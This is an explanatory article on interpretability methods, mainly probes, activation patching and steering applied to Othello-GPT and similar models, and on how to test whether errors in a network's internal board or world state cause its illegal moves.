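# Testing whether internal world-state errors cause output errors by repairing or corrupting activations

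## What an internal world-state error is, and the models used to study it

While computing an answer, some neural networks encode the situation their input describes. A network given the moves of a board game may encode which squares hold which pieces, and one given a list of turns may encode where on the map those turns lead. An internal world-state error is a mismatch between this encoding and the actual situation. A wrong answer may result from such a mismatch, or from an error in a later step of the computation despite a correct encoding. Researchers try to tell these cases apart by editing the encoding while the network runs and observing the effect on the answer.

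The board game Othello gives a small example. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board whose four central squares start full. Each disc must go on an empty square and trap at least one opposing disc. Opposing discs are trapped when they form an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal run between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move misses the turn. The game ends when neither player can move, and whoever has more discs wins.

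In the opening position of Othello, with letters for rows and numbers for columns, black has discs on D4 and E5, and white has discs on D5 and E4. Black plays C5, which traps the white disc on D5 and turns it black. A network given only this move might output B5 as white's reply. B5 is illegal because the black discs below it on C5, D5 and E5 have no white disc at the far end. If D5 had stayed white, B5 would have been legal because it would have trapped C5. Two different errors could therefore produce this output. The network's encoding may still have had a white disc on D5, and the later steps correctly found a legal move for the wrong board. Or the encoding may have had D5 right, and the later steps applied the rule incorrectly.

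The *world state* is the true situation that the input implies, here the contents of all 64 squares after C5. The *internal state* is the network's encoding of it. A *state error* is a mismatch between the two, and an *output error* is a wrong answer or action, such as the move B5. A *readout failure* is an output error that occurs even though the internal state is correct.

The same ambiguity arises outside Othello. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) starts from the problem that one cannot tell from a language model's wrong answer whether the model lacked the information or had it and did not use it. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) studied a network trained on routes through Manhattan and traced its illegal turns to faulty tracking of its position on a largely accurate street map. Those turns had looked like evidence that the map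 itself was incoherent.

### Othello-GPT

Much of the research uses Othello-GPT, a small network that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) built in *Emergent World Representations* to see what a network learns from move lists alone. It is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with 8 layers, a width of 512 and, according to *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), about 25 million parameters. Its input is a sequence of *tokens*, the units a transformer processes, and each token stands for one of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. It was trained to predict the next move in 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. The training did not reward good play, and any legal move counts as correct, which makes output errors easy to define.

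Li and colleagues found that the trained network's top-ranked move was illegal in only 0.01% of cases on games held back from training, compared with 93.29% for the same network before training. A version trained on championship games did worse, at 5.17%. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy on games that never open with C5, a restriction that excludes a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

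Those figures count only the top-ranked move. Cao and colleagues instead had the network generate 1,000 whole games, drawing each move at random according to the probabilities the network assigned, and 885 of the games were legal throughout. The two results are compatible, since random drawing will sometimes pick a move to which the network gave little probability. But it matters which kind of error a study explains, because an illegal move drawn by chance is little evidence that the network's internal board state was wrong.

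Cao and colleagues also sort illegal moves by the rule they break: the square is already occupied, the square is empty but the disc traps nothing, or the move would have been legal for the other player. These may result, respectively, from encoding an occupied square as empty, a disc in the wrong colour, or the wrong player as next to move, but confirming this requires looking inside the network.

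### Why games and toy worlds

Othello suits this work because the world state is always known. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that the move sequence and the rules together determine a unique board at every step, and that a move's legality depends on discs across the whole board, not on a simple feature of the last move. A short program can replay the game, list the contents of every square, and check the network's output against the legal moves. There is usually no such program for ordinary text. Nobody can write down the full state of affairs that a newspaper article implies, so nobody can say exactly where a network's encoding of it is wrong.

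Mazes, street grids and some artificial language tasks share this advantage. For instance, Ravulapalli and colleagues give a language model a prompt that randomly pairs eight nouns with eight obligations, then ask about one of them. Because the pairs change on every trial, the model cannot answer from what it learned in training, and the correct internal state is the pairing given in the prompt.

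Results from Othello-GPT may not carry over to language models. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, a write-up of his experiments, Neel Nanda lists several differences: Othello has far fewer states than the real world, it has an exact solution, and Othello-GPT is probably larger than its task requires, whereas language models are always too small for theirs. He calls extrapolation to language models speculative, which seems right.

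### Layers, positions and the residual stream

Othello-GPT converts each move into a vector of 512 numbers and keeps one such vector for each *position* in the sequence, so that after ten moves it is working on ten vectors. These pass through the eight layers in order. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from it and adds the result. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the *residual stream*. Writing $h_{\ell,t}$ for the residual stream at position $t$ as it enters layer $\ell$, a layer does two things:

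$$m_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell,t} + \text{Attention}_\ell(h_{\ell,1},\dots,h_{\ell,t})$$

$$h_{\ell+1,t} = m_{\ell,t} + \text{MLP}_\ell(m_{\ell,t})$$

The attention step moves information from earlier positions to the current one. The MLP step (for "multilayer perceptron", a small conventional network) processes each position separately. After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector at the latest position into a score, called a *logit*, for each possible next move. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

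An *activation* is any value the network computes during a run. The vectors $h_{\ell,t}$ are the most important activations here because every later layer depends on them. Elhage and colleagues point out that information one layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless another layer removes it. If an early layer writes "D5 is white" into the stream, later layers will use that information, but an experimenter can in principle change it before those layers run.

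### Reading the internal state

To find out what an activation encodes, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the activation as input and predicts some variable, such as the contents of D5. They train it on many games in which they know the answer and test it on others. A *linear probe* computes a weighted sum of the 512 numbers for each possible answer,

$$p(h) = \text{softmax}(Wh),$$

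where $W$ is a table of learned weights. A *nonlinear probe* puts an extra layer of computation in between and can pick up more complicated patterns. That extra power is also a weakness. Nanda's write-up gives the extreme case of a probe so powerful that it recovers the list of moves from the activations and works out the board for itself, in which case its accuracy would say nothing about whether the network had done so.

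Early work on Othello-GPT shows that an ill-suited probe can make a board that the network has encoded almost perfectly appear full of errors. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, while nonlinear probes got as few as 1.7% wrong, which suggested that the network encodes the board nonlinearly. (Nonlinear probes on an untrained network got more than 25% wrong, so their accuracy on the trained network came partly from what it had learned.) *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) instead used a linear probe to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. This probe reached 99.6% accuracy, against about 75% for a linear probe on black and white. Encoding discs as "mine" and "yours"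 is simpler because the network predicts moves for both sides, and a legal move for black is a legal move for white once every disc changes colour.

Even a very good probe leaves some doubt about individual squares. Cao and colleagues report an accuracy of 99.4% per square after layer 5, so the probe's reading differs from the true board on roughly one square in every two or three 64-square boards. Some of these mismatches may be errors in the model's internal state and others errors by the probe, and the accuracy figure alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

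There is a simpler way to find where a variable sits in the activations, which involves no classifier. Collect activations from many games in which D5 is the mover's own and average them, do the same for games in which D5 is the opponent's, and subtract:

$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{D5 mine}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{D5 yours})$$

The result is a *mean-difference direction*. Some researchers subtract the average over all values of the variable instead. Differences between the games that are unrelated to D5 tend to cancel in the averages. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), a survey of methods for adapting language models, presents this subtraction as one standard way to obtain a vector that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations.

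### Editing the internal state

Two basic edits underlie nearly all the experiments. One is *activation patching*, which replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another, the donor:

$$h_{\ell,t} \leftarrow h^{\text{donor}}_{\ell,t}$$

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the procedure with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The experimenter then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, replaces one activation with its saved counterpart, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the one for "Rome" falls, the replaced activation carried information about the landmark. Repeating this across layers shows where that information is located. The two prompts should differ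 as little as possible, because a patch transfers everything in the saved activation, not only the fact of interest. If the Louvre prompt were in Italian, the same procedure would locate the language of the sentence. In Othello, patching from a game that differs from the original on five squares transfers all five differences.

The other edit is *steering*, which adds a chosen vector while the network runs:

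$$h_{\ell,t} \leftarrow h_{\ell,t} + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ might be a mean-difference direction or, as in the experiments of Nanda and colleagues, a direction taken from a linear probe. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. Steering can in principle alter a single square and leave the other 63 alone, but somebody has to choose $\alpha$. If it is too small nothing happens, and if it is too large the activation ends up unlike anything the network normally computes. Ravulapalli and colleagues tie the strength to the length of the activation. They take the mean activation $\mu_{\text{new}}$ for the obligation they want to write in, subtract the mean $\mu_{\text{old}}$ for the one the model gave, scale the difference to length one, and add

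$$\alpha \, \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{\mu_{\text{new}} - \mu_{\text{old}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{new}} - \mu_{\text{old}} \rVert}$$

so that $\alpha = 0.5$ means a push half as long as the activation itself. Li and colleagues, who had only a nonlinear probe and hence no single direction to add, adjusted the activation in small steps until the probe reported the board they wanted.

Either edit can be used for repair or corruption. A *clean run* produces a correct output, and a *failing run* produces a wrong one. A *repair* writes the correct world state into a failing run. For example, if the network outputs the illegal move B5 and wrongly encodes D5 as white, the experimenter changes the encoding of D5 to black and checks whether the network then outputs a legal move. A *corruption* writes a false world state into a clean run, for instance by changing the encoding of D5 to white when the network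 would otherwise output a legal move.

### Encoded, used, and to blame

People easily confuse three questions about an internal state: whether the network encodes the world state, whether it uses that encoding, and whether errors in the encoding cause errors in the output.

Correct behaviour does not show that a network encodes the state of the world. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, note that a program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table, and that it would be odd to say the table contains a model of the game. They propose that a network contains a world model if some simple function, such as a linear one, maps its activations to a simplified description of the world. They add conditions to exclude trivial cases, one of which is that an equally simple function must not be able to extract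 the same description directly from the input. In Othello, for example, a linear rule can determine from the move list whether a square is empty, since a square is full once somebody has played there. A probe that detects empty squares is therefore weak evidence of a world model. The colour of a disc depends on every capture since it was placed, and in general no linear rule can determine it from the move list.

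A network may also encode a world model without using it. The same three authors imagine a layer whose activations fall into two parts, with the world model in one part and all later layers depending only on the other. A probe would find the world model even though it had no effect on the output. To show that a network uses an encoding, an experimenter has to change the encoding and see whether the output changes to match. Both teams that edited Othello-GPT's encoding of the board found that its moves followed the edited board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the resulting picture as a two-step procedure in which the network updates its encoding of the board and then predicts legal moves from it.

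That still doesn't explain why the network fails when it does. Most edits of this kind start from a run without errors. They show that a false board can lead to a move that is illegal on the true one, but not that the network's own illegal moves arise this way. In a given failing run, the encoding may be correct, which makes the failure a readout failure. The encoding may also be wrong on a square that doesn't affect the move. For example, a mistake about H8 cannot explain an illegal move at B5. Or a third factor, such as an unusually long or strange input, may have degraded the encoding and the output separately. The claim that needs testing is *error precedence*, meaning that the state error occurs at an earlier layer or token than the output error and causes it.

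## What repairing or corrupting the state can show about the cause of an error

If Othello-GPT outputs the illegal move B5 while a probe reads the black disc on D5 as white, at least four explanations fit the evidence. The most obvious is error precedence.

### Rival explanations of an output error

Something about the input may have caused both errors. A game of fifty moves, for example, might degrade the encoding of D5 and separately disrupt the later layers that apply the capture rule, so that they would have produced an illegal move even from a correct board. Beckmann and colleagues found a plausible common cause in the Manhattan network. Its encoding of the taxi's position weakens sharply when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Such states make up 0.1% of those on ordinary training routes, but 5.4% of those in the test that produced the illegal turns.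 A condition that rare in training could affect more than one part of the network. But if long rides cause illegal turns only by weakening the encoded position, they are compatible with error precedence, because the state error still leads to the output error.

Another possibility is a readout failure: the network had D5 right all along and the probe misread it.

Finally, an earlier output error may have caused the state error. When a network generates a whole game, each move it makes becomes input for the next. After an illegal move, the rules no longer define a board, so the network has no correct state to encode, and later errors give little evidence of what caused the first one. Experimenters can avoid this by feeding the network fixed records of legal games, so that its own predictions never enter the input, or by letting it generate freely and studying only the first illegal move in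 each game.

An experiment by Beckmann and colleagues bears on this last account. At each step, with 75% probability, they replaced the network's chosen turn with the legal turn it rated least likely. They stopped forcing turns when the taxi had only just enough moves left to reach its destination. A single forced turn disturbed the encoded position no more than an ordinary turn did. Yet 25.6% of the rides included an illegal turn, because repeated forcing led the taxi along improbable routes and left it far from its destination late in the ride, where the encoding is weak. The forced turns were all legal, so the experiment does not test what follows an outright error, but it suggests that a run of unlikely outputs can gradually corrupt the state even if no single one does.

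### Precedence across layers and across tokens

A state error can precede an output error in two ways. Within a single position in the sequence, the network's representation of D5 may be wrong after layer 5 and the illegal move may emerge after layer 8. Computation within a position runs in one direction through the layers, so the illegal move cannot have caused the state error. The errors can also be several tokens apart. The network might represent D5 incorrectly at move 20, go on making legal moves that don't depend on D5, and make an illegal move at move 24, when D5 matters. The move at 24 cannot have caused the earlier state error, but if the network is generating its own game, an odd move at 18 may have.

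Neither kind of order rules out a common cause. If long games make the board representation less accurate at layer 4 and separately disrupt how the model applies the capture rule at layer 7, the state error will always come first without contributing to the illegal move.

An error may begin in an earlier layer than the one where it becomes visible. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Weight Patching* that a component can look decisive when it only collects or amplifies signals from earlier components. In Othello-GPT, an edit at layer 5 might therefore correct an error that arose at layer 2.

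### What paired observations leave open

One way to try to settle whether state errors cause output errors is to check how often the two occur together across many cases. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) did something close to this in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, using questions in place of probes. They gave 18 systems 19,663 situations from household simulators, text games, customer service and other settings. Most of the systems were fast models that pick an action from a list without writing out any reasoning. For each situation, they asked for the next action and, separately, for facts such as what the agent was holding or whether its last action had succeeded. The table gives the results for JEV, a fast commercial model, and for GPT-6.1 Sol, a reasoning model used as a reference.

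| Facts | Action | JEV | GPT-6.1 Sol | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | Right | 66.0% | 84.4% | That the system understood every relevant fact |
| All right | Wrong | 17.3% | 9.9% | That the fault lies purely in the decision |
| Some wrong | Right | 10.4% | 4.0% | That the system used a shortcut, or that the wrong fact mattered |
| Some wrong | Wrong | 6.4% | 1.7% | That the wrong fact caused the wrong action |

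The last row corresponds to an illegal move made while the internal board state was wrong. Some of the wrong facts in that row may not have caused the error. The six most accurate systems still chose a right action in 62–70% of the situations where they had at least one fact wrong, so wrong facts are often harmless.

The second row is no easier to interpret. For the same six systems, 73–85% of wrong actions came with every fact right, which looks like a large number of readout failures. But the questions may have missed a fact on which the action depended. Li, Krishnan and Padman propose a check that doesn't involve the model at all. Take all the situations $S$ that share the same correct answers to the questions, and let $G(s)$ be the set of right actions in situation $s$. The questions cover enough only if at least one action is right in every one of those situations:

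$$\bigcap_{s \in S} G(s) \neq \emptyset$$

Othello passes this check if the reading covers all 64 squares and the player to move, since these determine the legal moves. A reading of square D5 alone would fail. Passing shows only that the facts the questions ask about determine the action, and the model may still not use them.

Strict grading also accounts for some of the second row. Li, Krishnan and Padman looked ahead from the actions they had marked wrong even though GPT-6.1 had read correctly. In three simulators, 34%, 64% and 96% of these actions were as good as the ones they had accepted.

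They learned more by changing the input. They built 1,200 situations in which the facts provably determined the correct action, and added each system's own earlier answers about the facts to its prompt. JEV, which read the facts almost perfectly, improved from 79.1% correct actions to 96.8%. GPT-6.1 rose only from 92.8% to 93.1%. It had misread at least one relevant fact in 60 of the 86 errors it made without the added answers, and those answers repeated its misreadings. This suggests that JEV's errors came mostly from combining facts it could read, and GPT-6.1's mostly from misreading them. In the original situations, both systems had made most of their errors with every fact right, and the paired counts did not show this difference.

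### What a repair shows

Editing the activations brings the same kind of test inside the network. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define two quantities that match the two kinds of edit. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that an effect would not have occurred without its supposed cause, given that both did occur. For the state error it is

$$PN = P(\text{output right if the state were right} \mid \text{state wrong, output wrong})$$

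and this is what a repair tests. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that the cause would have produced the effect, given that neither occurred:

$$PS = P(\text{output wrong if the state were wrong} \mid \text{state right, output right})$$

This is what a corruption tests. Tian and Pearl show that frequencies alone determine neither quantity, even when there is no common cause. In medicine, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without an exposure. A network is easier to study because an experimenter can run it twice on the same input, once with the edit and once without. The comparison is reliable only to the extent that the edit changes the state and nothing else.

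Heimersheim and Nanda call patching activations from a clean run into a failing one *denoising*, and say it tests whether the clean activations are *sufficient* to restore the behaviour. They call the reverse *noising*, which tests whether the clean activations are *necessary* to maintain it. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score other models' answers, pairs the terms the same way. "Sufficient" and "necessary" here describe the correct activations, and the two terms swap when they describe the error. If the correct state is sufficient to restore a legal move, then the state error was necessary for the illegal one.

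A successful repair is good evidence that the illegal move depended on the wrong state in that run. The input length and the later layers were unchanged, so neither could have caused the error without the wrong state. But a repair can also succeed by supplying the answer instead of correcting the state. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that an activation copied from a clean run carries the results of every earlier layer in that run. Near the end of the network, those results include the answer, so replacing the whole activation there will restore a legal move whatever caused the illegal one. A repair therefore has to write in only that D5 is black and let the later layers compute the move. An edit may also help just by disturbing the network, so experimenters compare it with a random edit of the same size.

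A failed repair is much harder to interpret. The error may have been a readout failure, a common cause may have damaged both the state and the later layers, or the edit may have been too weak or made in the wrong layer. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, ran into this problem when studying language models that played games with hidden information, such as a simplified poker. Linear probes could often read the hidden facts from the activations more accurately than the models could state them, and acting optimally on the probes' readings would have improved the payoff in about 95% of games. But when they steered the activations towards a particular belief, the models' actions changed only weakly. They conclude that the models convert beliefs into actions poorly. This may well be right, but steering would also have had a weak effect if the later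 layers relied on another encoding of those facts that the steering didn't change.

### What a corruption shows

If writing a false board into a clean run produces an illegal move, then the later layers use the encoded board, and a false board can cause errors. The evidence is stronger if the new errors are moves that would be legal on the false board. After an edit that turns D5 white, B5 should become more likely, while moves that are illegal on both boards should not. If the edit made every illegal move similarly more likely, it would look more like general damage.

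None of this shows that the network's natural errors arise in the same way. Nearly all of them may be readout failures, and any natural state errors may be weaker than the ones the experimenter introduces.

The way an experimenter makes a network fail also seems to affect what the test finds. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 XL recalls facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They made it fail either by adding random noise to its representation of the landmark's name or by substituting another landmark, and then restored the activations of a few layers at a time. The largest effect of restoring the MLP layers was two to five times as large after noise as after substitution. They suspect that noise pushes the network outside the range in which it normally operates. Since the results can differ this much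 between two artificial failures, they may differ again for an error the network makes on its own.

Corrupting the state gives better evidence about natural errors when the corruption copies faults seen in real failures than when it inserts a sharp false position. Beckmann and colleagues took rides on which the network had located the taxi correctly, then weakened the position signal and added noise to it, as happens in natural failures. The network then made illegal turns, but this result doesn't show how many natural errors arise this way.

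The output can stay correct after a corruption even if the network uses the board. The corrupted square may be irrelevant to the chosen move, or the network may store the correct colour somewhere else.

### Redundant causes

Heimersheim and Nanda use two simple circuits to show how making one edit at a time can miss a real cause. In one, the output is right only if A *and* B are both right. Suppose A is the colour of D5 and B is the encoding of whose turn it is, and both are wrong. Repairing either one alone leaves the error because the other is still wrong, so each looks irrelevant. Only repairing both shows that they mattered. The same thing happens when a state error and a readout failure occur in the same run and either would have been enough to produce the illegal move.

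In the second circuit the output is right if A *or* B is right, as might happen if the network kept two copies of D5. Repairing either copy works, but corrupting only one does nothing. Real networks have similar *backup heads*, attention components that contribute little until another component fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backups made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, leaving only 30% of the original component's effect visible. Single edits therefore tend to understate how much a state matters, and a low repair rate is weak evidence against error precedence unless the experimenter has also tried repairing several places together.

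### Measuring the effect of an edit

Three of the usual measures are simple proportions:

- The *repair rate* is the share of repaired failing runs whose output becomes correct.
- The *induced error rate* is the share of corrupted clean runs whose output becomes wrong.
- *Collateral damage* is the share of correct outputs that an edit turns wrong. For a repair, the experimenter measures it by applying the same procedure to runs that were already correct.

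A repair can also make correct outputs wrong, which matters because correct outputs usually far outnumber errors. When Li, Krishnan and Padman added each system's own factual answers to its prompt in the original situations, four of the stronger systems corrected 25–34% of the wrong actions they had taken despite getting every fact right. They also changed 2–4% of their right actions to wrong ones, and there were about five times as many right actions as wrong actions of that kind. If 30% and 3% are taken as typical, the new errors cancel about half of the improvement.

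Proportions count only outputs that change from wrong to right or the reverse, so they miss an edit that almost works. *Normalised recovery* measures how far the edit moves the network towards the correct output:

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{failing}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{failing}}}$$

$M$ is some score for the output. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one, which in the running example could be the logit of the strongest legal move minus that of B5. If this difference is −1 in the failing run, 3 in the clean run and 2 after the repair, then

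$$R = \frac{2-(-1)}{3-(-1)} = 0.75$$

A value of 0 means the edit had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Values can fall outside this range, and the ratio becomes unstable if the clean and failing runs score almost the same. Heimersheim and Nanda note that an edit that damages the network indiscriminately can also look like a recovery, because it will often lower the wrong answer's logit, which was high to begin with. Looking at the two logits separately reveals this.

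A clean run is also harder to find for natural errors, because the network fails on the input under study. In Othello, different orders of moves sometimes lead to the same board. If the network succeeds on one order and fails on another, the successful game can serve as the clean run.

### An invented example

The numbers here are invented. An experimenter runs a network on 1,000 Othello positions, reads the board from its activations and checks its move.

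| | Output wrong | Output correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| State wrong | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| State correct | 40 | 870 | 910 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The network fails on 67% of the positions where its state is wrong and on 4.4% of those where it is right. Tian and Pearl show that such rates give the probability of necessity under two assumptions. One is that no common cause is at work. The other is that a state error never prevents an output error. In that case

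$$PN = 1 - \frac{P(\text{output wrong} \mid \text{state right})}{P(\text{output wrong} \mid \text{state wrong})} = 1 - \frac{0.044}{0.667} \approx 0.93$$

so the state error would be to blame for about 56 of the 60 errors that accompany it.

The experimenter then writes the correct board into the 60 failing runs with a wrong state. This fixes 48 of them, a repair rate of 80%. A random edit of the same size fixes 6, presumably because a legal move in those runs already scored almost as high as the illegal one, so any disturbance could change which move the model chose. Subtracting these 6 leaves 42, so about 42 of the 100 errors are due to the state. This estimate may be slightly too low, because if the correct board would have fixed those 6 runs even without the disturbance, the number is 48.

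The estimate from the counts was 56, which is 14 more than the 42 from the repair. Two things could explain the difference. Positions where the network's internal board state is wrong may also be difficult in other ways, so some of the illegal moves would have occurred anyway. The first estimate assumed there was no such common cause. Alternatively, the repair may have missed a second copy of the board in some runs, which would make 42 too low. Repairing more layers at once would help distinguish between these explanations.

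In another 40 errors, the state was correct. If the probe read those boards accurately, these errors are readout failures, and we would not expect repairing the board to fix them.

The same repair might also break outputs that were already correct. If it broke 5% of the 900 correct outputs, it would spoil 45, almost as many as the 48 it fixed, so it would be nearly useless for improving the network. That much damage would also cast some doubt on the causal estimate, because an edit that only wrote in the correct board should rarely break a run that already had the board right.

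Corrupting the state at the 870 positions where both state and output were correct would not change the estimate of 42, however high the induced error rate.

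## Checking that the internal state is wrong before the output is

The invented example assumed that the experimenter already knew which 60 of the 100 failing runs had a wrong internal board. In a real experiment, the experimenter learns this from a probe, so the count of state errors can include the probe's mistakes. Before any repair, the experimenter needs to establish that the internal board was wrong, and that it was wrong before the model output the illegal move.

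### Finding candidate state errors

The experimenter first trains the probe on games that are not used again in the experiment. Cao and colleagues used 20,000 games of 58 positions each, with 70% for training and 15% each for validation and testing, and kept all positions from a game in the same set. Consecutive positions share most of their discs, so shuffling individual positions would put near-copies of the training boards in the test set. Cao and colleagues also warn that changing the random seed does not make a repeat of their experiments independent, because their procedure draws only from the first one or two percent of a sorted collection.

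The next step is to train a probe at each layer and choose a layer by probe accuracy on the validation games. Choosing by test accuracy would favour whichever layer happened to do well on the test games. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, excluded one of their older plots for this reason. In Othello-GPT, probe accuracy is nearly the same after layers 5 (99.40%), 6 (99.48%) and 7 (99.43%). When accuracies are this close, the earliest layer is the most useful because more computation follows it that could depend on what the probe reads.

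The experimenter then needs runs in which the model makes an error. These are rare in Othello-GPT. At the 0.01% error rate that Li and colleagues measured, finding 100 illegal top-ranked moves takes about a million positions, or some 17,000 full games. If a run contains several errors, only the first is usable. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) followed this rule by taking the first wrong equation from each worked solution to a word problem that contained mistakes. This excludes equations that are wrong only because they reuse an earlier wrong number.

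Finally, the experimenter reads the state at earlier layers and tokens. Suppose the network is processing a legal game and ranks the illegal move $a$ first after move $t$. Let $b_t$ be the true board and $\hat b_{\ell,t}$ the board that the probe reads at layer $\ell$. A state error could explain the move if, at some layer well before the output,

$$a \notin \text{Legal}(b_t) \quad\text{and}\quad a \in \text{Legal}(\hat b_{\ell,t})$$

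The move breaks the rules on the true board but not on the probed one. To find where the mistake began, the experimenter compares the probe's reading at each earlier move with the true board at that time. If the reading for a disc is wrong from move 20 until the illegal move at 24, that error is a plausible cause. It is a much weaker candidate if the reading is correct again from move 22 onwards. If the probed board first looks wrong after the last layer, the readings do not show whether the internal error or the output error came first.

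A probe can also miss information that matters, so a run may contain a state error even when the probe finds none. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that reading only the last token at fixed layers may miss information held earlier in the sequence. It also cites an experiment in which adding certain vectors changed a model's output in 5 of 72 settings where none of three decoding methods could recover the answer.

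### How probe mistakes pass for state errors

Suppose the network's board is always perfect, and the probe misreads each square 1% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that it misreads at least one of the 64 squares is

$$1 - 0.99^{64} \approx 0.47$$

An experimenter who counted every mismatch as a state error would report state errors in about 47% of the failing runs, even though the network had made none. With the 99.4% accuracy that Cao and colleagues report, the figure would still be 32%.

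In practice, a probe's misreadings are unlikely to be independent. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, found that their chess probes identified pieces less accurately as the game went on. If misreadings cluster like this, they affect fewer boards than the calculation suggests, but they may fall on the same difficult positions where the network tends to fail. Apparent state errors would then coincide with output errors even if the probe had misread a correct internal state every time.

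Most misreadings have no bearing on the illegal move, though. Take white's illegal reply B5 again, with black discs below it on C5, D5 and E5 and an empty square on F5. If the probe gets just one square wrong, B5 becomes legal only if that square is D5, E5 or F5 and the probe reads it as white. The probability of misreading any of those three is

$$1 - 0.99^{3} \approx 0.03$$

and some of those misreadings would be of the wrong kind, such as reading D5 as empty. So checking whether the illegal move is legal on the probed board cuts the false alarms in this position from 47% to less than 3%. A move late in the game may depend on more squares, so it is worth measuring the false-alarm rate directly. One way is to take clean runs from the same stage of the game, pick the illegal move that the network ranked highest, and count how often it looks legal on the probed board. If that happens in 4%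 of clean runs and 40% of failing runs, probe mistakes are unlikely to explain the difference.

Whole-board accuracy can also make a probe look better than it is, since empty squares are easy to read. One of Balogh and Jelasity's probes was right on 84% of all squares, but on only 60% of those that held a piece or that the probe read as holding one. Misreading a single piece can also change which moves appear legal. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) describes a position in which a model has to move the queen on c8 while its king is in check. The only legal destination is c7, where the queen blocks the attack. A probe that missed only the attacking piece would be right on 63 of 64 squares, but many illegal queen moves would look legal on the board it read.

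The probe also has to read the right variable. In the Manhattan network, Beckmann and colleagues found the error in the representation of the taxi's position, which a probe for the street map alone would have missed.

### Forcing chess models into illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity searched for games that provoke errors instead of waiting for errors to occur naturally. They trained 24 chess models, one for each combination of six game collections and four training objectives. Each model had 12 layers and 86 million parameters. Three of the collections contained random legal games, and the rest contained games played by humans or chess programs. Two of the objectives were to predict the next token and to predict all the legal continuations. The other two combined each of these with training a linear probe, jointly with the model, to output the board. On ordinary unseen games, the models trained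 on the largest collections made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time.

Each model then played black against an adversary that made only legal moves, starting from 1,000 ten-move openings taken from the model's training games. One adversary, the *illegal move oracle*, chose the move after which the model gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. Another, the *board state oracle*, chose the move that made the probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible. If the models make illegal moves because they represent the board incorrectly, and the probe reads that representation, the board state oracle should also lead them to make illegal moves.

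The board state oracle was much less effective than the illegal move oracle. Against the model trained on ten million random games to predict the next token, the illegal move oracle succeeded in 97.2% of games and the board state oracle in 54.1%. Choosing white's moves at random succeeded in 67.3%.

Balogh and Jelasity sort the resulting errors into seven types:

- moving a piece from an empty square
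- moving the opponent's piece
- moving a piece that has no legal move, for example because it is blocked or cannot answer a check
- moving a movable piece in a direction it cannot go
- other illegal moves, such as jumping over a piece or castling when the rules forbid it
- producing something that is not a move in the notation
- predicting the end of the game when it has not ended.

They argue that only the first two clearly indicate an error in the model's internal board. A model that moves a bishop shielding its king from attack may represent the attacker incorrectly, or it may represent the whole board correctly and misapply the rule about checks. Pieces with no legal move and the "other" group were always among the most common error types, so the type of error usually doesn't identify its cause. Even a move from an empty square is not conclusive, because a model could correctly encode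 the square as empty and still choose that move.

They therefore also checked the illegal moves forced by the board state oracle against the probed board. Between 42.5% and 97.7% of these moves, depending on the model, were illegal there too, and the share was always above 80% for the models trained on the largest collections. (This follows the table's caption. The main text describes the figures the other way round, but the study's argument fits only the caption's reading.) If a move is also illegal on the probed board, errors in that board don't explain why the model made it. From these shares and the board state oracle's poor results, they infer that the probed board has only a weak causal link to the models' moves.

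### Does a weak causal link follow?

The board state oracle looks weak partly because of how successes are counted. The totals include games in which the model wrongly predicted the end, and probably many that ran past 150 moves, the maximum length in training, after which the models became extremely unreliable. Balogh and Jelasity also report illegal moves separately. By that measure, the board state oracle did better than random play against 11 of the 12 models trained on random games, though in one case by a negligible margin. Against the model trained on ten million random games to predict the next token, it forced an illegal move in 13.4% of games, compared with 9.3% for random play. Its games were also much shorter, averaging 44 moves against 107, so illegal moves were about three and a half times as frequent per move. This weakens the claim that confusing the probe has little to do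 with illegal moves. It does not show that false boards caused the illegal moves, because some positions may be hard for both the probe and the model.

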